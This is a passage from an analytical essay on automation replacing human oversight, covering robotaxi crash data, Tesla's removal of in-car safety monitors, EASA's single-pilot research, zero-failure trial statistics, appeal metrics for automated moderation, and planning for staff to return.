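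Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from having fewer people in the car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly severe crashes from several companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars were empty, and when they carried passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Sparing a driver from injury is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

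Total harm can also rise while the crash rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents with injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. They drove about 3.3 times as far in 2025, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. If those miles replaced human driving, the roads may have become safer. A city's emergency services still have to deal with the additional incidents, and with cars that block a road without hitting anything, as in the San Francisco blackout.

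Waymo's record is also weak evidence about other companies' software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as a human driver.

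Driverless metros have a longer record than robotaxis. Lille opened its first line in 1983, and dozens of cities have followed. But metro trains run on closed tracks, often separated from platforms by doors, and a train that loses its signal can usually stop without blocking anything but other trains. Their record supports removing operators where engineers can control the surroundings that tightly, which they can't do on a city street.

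People can also make a good system worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people did so on average in decision tasks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a large American city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better.

Suppose software makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a caseworker overrules it 200 times. If she is right in only 40 of those cases, she removes 40 errors and adds 160, so the total rises from 50 to 170. An office that keeps records can find out which caseworkers improve the results and ask them to stay.

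### What the second pilot does

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, hired Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as keeping both pilots at work. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

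The researchers reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They considered solo stretches of two to two and a half hours.

The second pilot's most general contribution is checking the first pilot's decisions. In one simulated flight, a pilot handling a medical emergency alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots discovered the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no complete substitute for the second pilot's checks.

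The second pilot also notices when the first is unwell. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot noticed after a minute and a half on average, and after four minutes at most. Manufacturers have suggested replacing this check with regular visits from the cabin crew. With a visit every 15 minutes, a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average, and the visitor might not recognise mild confusion. Cargo flights have no cabin crew. Eye trackers and other sensors can detect some signs of incapacitation, but no single instrument detects every kind.

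Having someone else present also helps keep a pilot alert. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot is a slow backup. People think less clearly after waking, and earlier research suggests that this can last up to 35 minutes. But after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeper would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

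None of this proves that the proposal is more dangerous. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise, though the experiment was small and the resting pilot was back in the cockpit before the fire started. European airlines already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes. The manufacturers' new equipment might also solve some of the problems, but they had not given the researchers details of it.

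Airport Technology reports that EASA has suspended its research into both this proposal and operating entire flights with one pilot. EASA's caution seems right, because proponents should have to show that something else will do the second pilot's job. Researchers also can't compare accident rates beforehand, as they can for robotaxis, because fatal airline accidents are too rare.

### What a clean record proves

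An organisation can put a number on how much a failure-free trial shows. If failures happen independently at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in 100,000 hours, an organisation needs about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. One hundred machines running day and night would take 125 days. A single failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 198 days.

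Even then, the target may be too lenient. One hundred machines running nonstop log a combined 876,000 hours a year, so one failure per 100,000 hours would mean almost nine failures a year. That rate is acceptable if a failure delays a letter, but not if it kills someone.

The formula also treats every hour as a separate test, which is wrong for machines that share software, maps and a network. Suppose a failure that stops the whole fleet, as the lost connection apparently did in Wuhan, happens about once a year. A 125-day trial has a 71% chance of missing it. For such failures, the organisation has 125 days of evidence, not 300,000 hours, and by the same formula a trial without one can't rule out a fleet-wide failure as often as every 42 days. Adding machines doesn't help, so either the trial has to last longer or engineers have to cause the shared failure on purpose, for example by cutting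 the connection to a few vehicles at a quiet hour.

Software updates also limit the evidence available for each version. If the company installs a new version every six weeks, 100 machines run each one for only about 100,000 hours in total. Even with no failures, that shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 34,000 hours, a limit three times higher than the target. The company would need about 300 machines to reach the target before the next update.

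Hours logged before an update are still some evidence about the new version, especially if the update changes only the passenger screen. Engineers can run the new version on recorded scenes, including all past failures, and release it to a few machines first. How much weight to give the earlier hours is a judgement, but they should get less when the update changes how the machine perceives or decides.

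Waymo's 271 million miles also cover many software versions, so they are better evidence about the company's process for approving releases than about the current version. Waymo makes a similar distinction, deciding whether a release is safe enough before deployment and using the crash record afterwards to check that process.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis gradually, but it has published little evidence to justify removing them. The service began in Austin in mid-2025 with an employee monitoring from the front passenger seat. According to Electrek, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeatedly promised to remove these monitors by the end of that year. Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy,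 who runs Tesla's AI work, said the company would start with a few unmonitored cars among the monitored ones and raise their share over time.

By August, Tesla's removal of monitors from its Austin cars looked nearly complete. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that users of a tracking app had recorded 170 rides in two weeks, in 54 cars, all without a monitor. The figures come from volunteers, so they may not represent the whole fleet. Tesla's remote assistants can still take the controls as a last resort, so the cars are at the fourth stage, acting with people on call.

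Starting with a few unmonitored cars was a good method because they drive in the same city and weather as the monitored ones. Tesla can compare the two groups and put the monitors back if the unmonitored cars do worse. Outsiders can't make that comparison. Electrek counted at least eight crashes in the fleet by January, but a count means little without the miles driven, and IIHS could obtain mileage only for Waymo. Most of those crashes also happened with monitors on board, so a fair assessment would add the crashes that the monitors prevented.

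The zero-failure formula can estimate how far Tesla would have to drive without a police-reportable crash to show a lower crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 such crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Tesla would therefore need about 740,000 miles (3 ÷ 4.06 = 0.74 million). If each of the 54 cars drove 100 miles a day, this would take 137 days, and the software would have to stay essentially the same throughout.

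Tesla may have better evidence that it hasn't published, and it may have missed Musk's deadlines because it was waiting for that evidence. But a deadline is a poor criterion for removing a monitor, because a public deadline gives engineers a reason to judge the results good enough when the date arrives.

### What appeals reveal about automated moderation

Social networks have been making a similar change, with less physical danger but many more decisions. In August 2025 TikTok told hundreds of its British trust and safety staff that their jobs were at risk, as it moved work elsewhere and relied more on AI. It said that automation took down more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules, though this figure doesn't measure how often the software was right.

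The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many users complain about moderation decisions, how many decisions they reverse, and how accurate their automated tools are. Since early 2026 these reports have had to follow a common template, which makes it easier to compare reporting periods.

Suppose an imaginary network replaces most of its moderators between two reports.

| | Before | After |
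|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 50,000 (5% of removals) | 80,000 (8% of removals) |
| Removals reversed | 15,000 (30% of appeals) | 36,000 (45% of appeals) |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 1.5% | 3.6% |

If the appeal rate and the share of appeals that succeed both rise, the software is probably making more mistakes, and the network should bring people back for the kinds of post that cause them. Either rate alone is harder to interpret. Appeals may rise because the network made the appeal button easier to find. If it hides the button, only the most determined users will appeal, and a larger share of appeals may succeed even though the software hasn't changed.

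An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. If posts in one language make up 2% of appeals, and their reversal rate doubles from 30% to 60%, the overall rate rises only to 30.6%. The network may have dismissed the only moderators who spoke that language, so it should report each language's reversal rate separately.

Appeal figures also leave out mistaken removals that nobody contests. In Michigan, fewer than 5,000 fraud findings had gone through appeals when the state's review overturned nearly 44,000 others. People who saw no notice, or had no hope of winning, did not appeal. The figures also omit harmful posts that the software leaves up, unless someone reports them. If similar software decides the appeals, it may repeat the original mistakes, and the low reversal rate would make the system look accurate. The EU law guards against this by requiring qualified staff to supervise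 decisions on complaints.

A random sample can fill most of these gaps. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the million removed posts and find that 80 should have stayed up. That suggests about 80,000 wrong removals, with a 95% range of roughly 65,000 to 98,000. Appeals corrected at most 36,000, so at least 29,000 probably remain. The network needs a second sample, of posts it left up, to estimate how much harmful material it missed. The reviewers need to speak the language and know the rules, so the network has to keep some moderators.

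### Why people can't simply come back

A company can hand work back to people only if somebody can still do it. On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. Trains were running again three days later with drivers on board, and automatic running resumed at the end of August. The railway company could switch to drivers because it still had people who could drive the trains and controls for them to use. Amazon could also tighten its reviews soon after its outages because it still employed engineers to do them.

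The benefits office would find it much harder to return to handling claims by hand. It receives 4,000 claims a week, and at half an hour each they would take 2,000 hours. With each caseworker spending 30 hours a week on claims, the office would need 67 caseworkers, and it has six. If every experienced caseworker could train two recruits in six months, the office would have 18 caseworkers after six months and 54 after a year, and would reach 67 only in the third round. Training would also leave the experienced caseworkers less time for claims.

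Rehiring former staff would be quicker, but some will have found other jobs, and those who return will be out of practice. The rules may have changed since they left. The office may also have switched off the screens they used, cancelled their access, and stopped collecting information that only people needed, such as notes from phone calls.

The office should therefore plan for a partial return. If fraud findings make up 5% of claims, caseworkers could take back all 200 a week using 100 of the team's 180 hours. A separate trigger for each type of claim lets the office act while six people can still handle the problem, whereas a single trigger for the whole system might not go off until the office needed all 67.

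It also helps to cut staff more slowly than the software takes over. The office could stop replacing people who leave, move others to related jobs where they can keep practising, and pay some former caseworkers to come back twice a year for a week of real claims. It should keep its last experienced people until the software has been through at least one full year, including the busiest month, a change in the rules and a major update. If the office can't afford to keep them that long, it has overestimated the savings.
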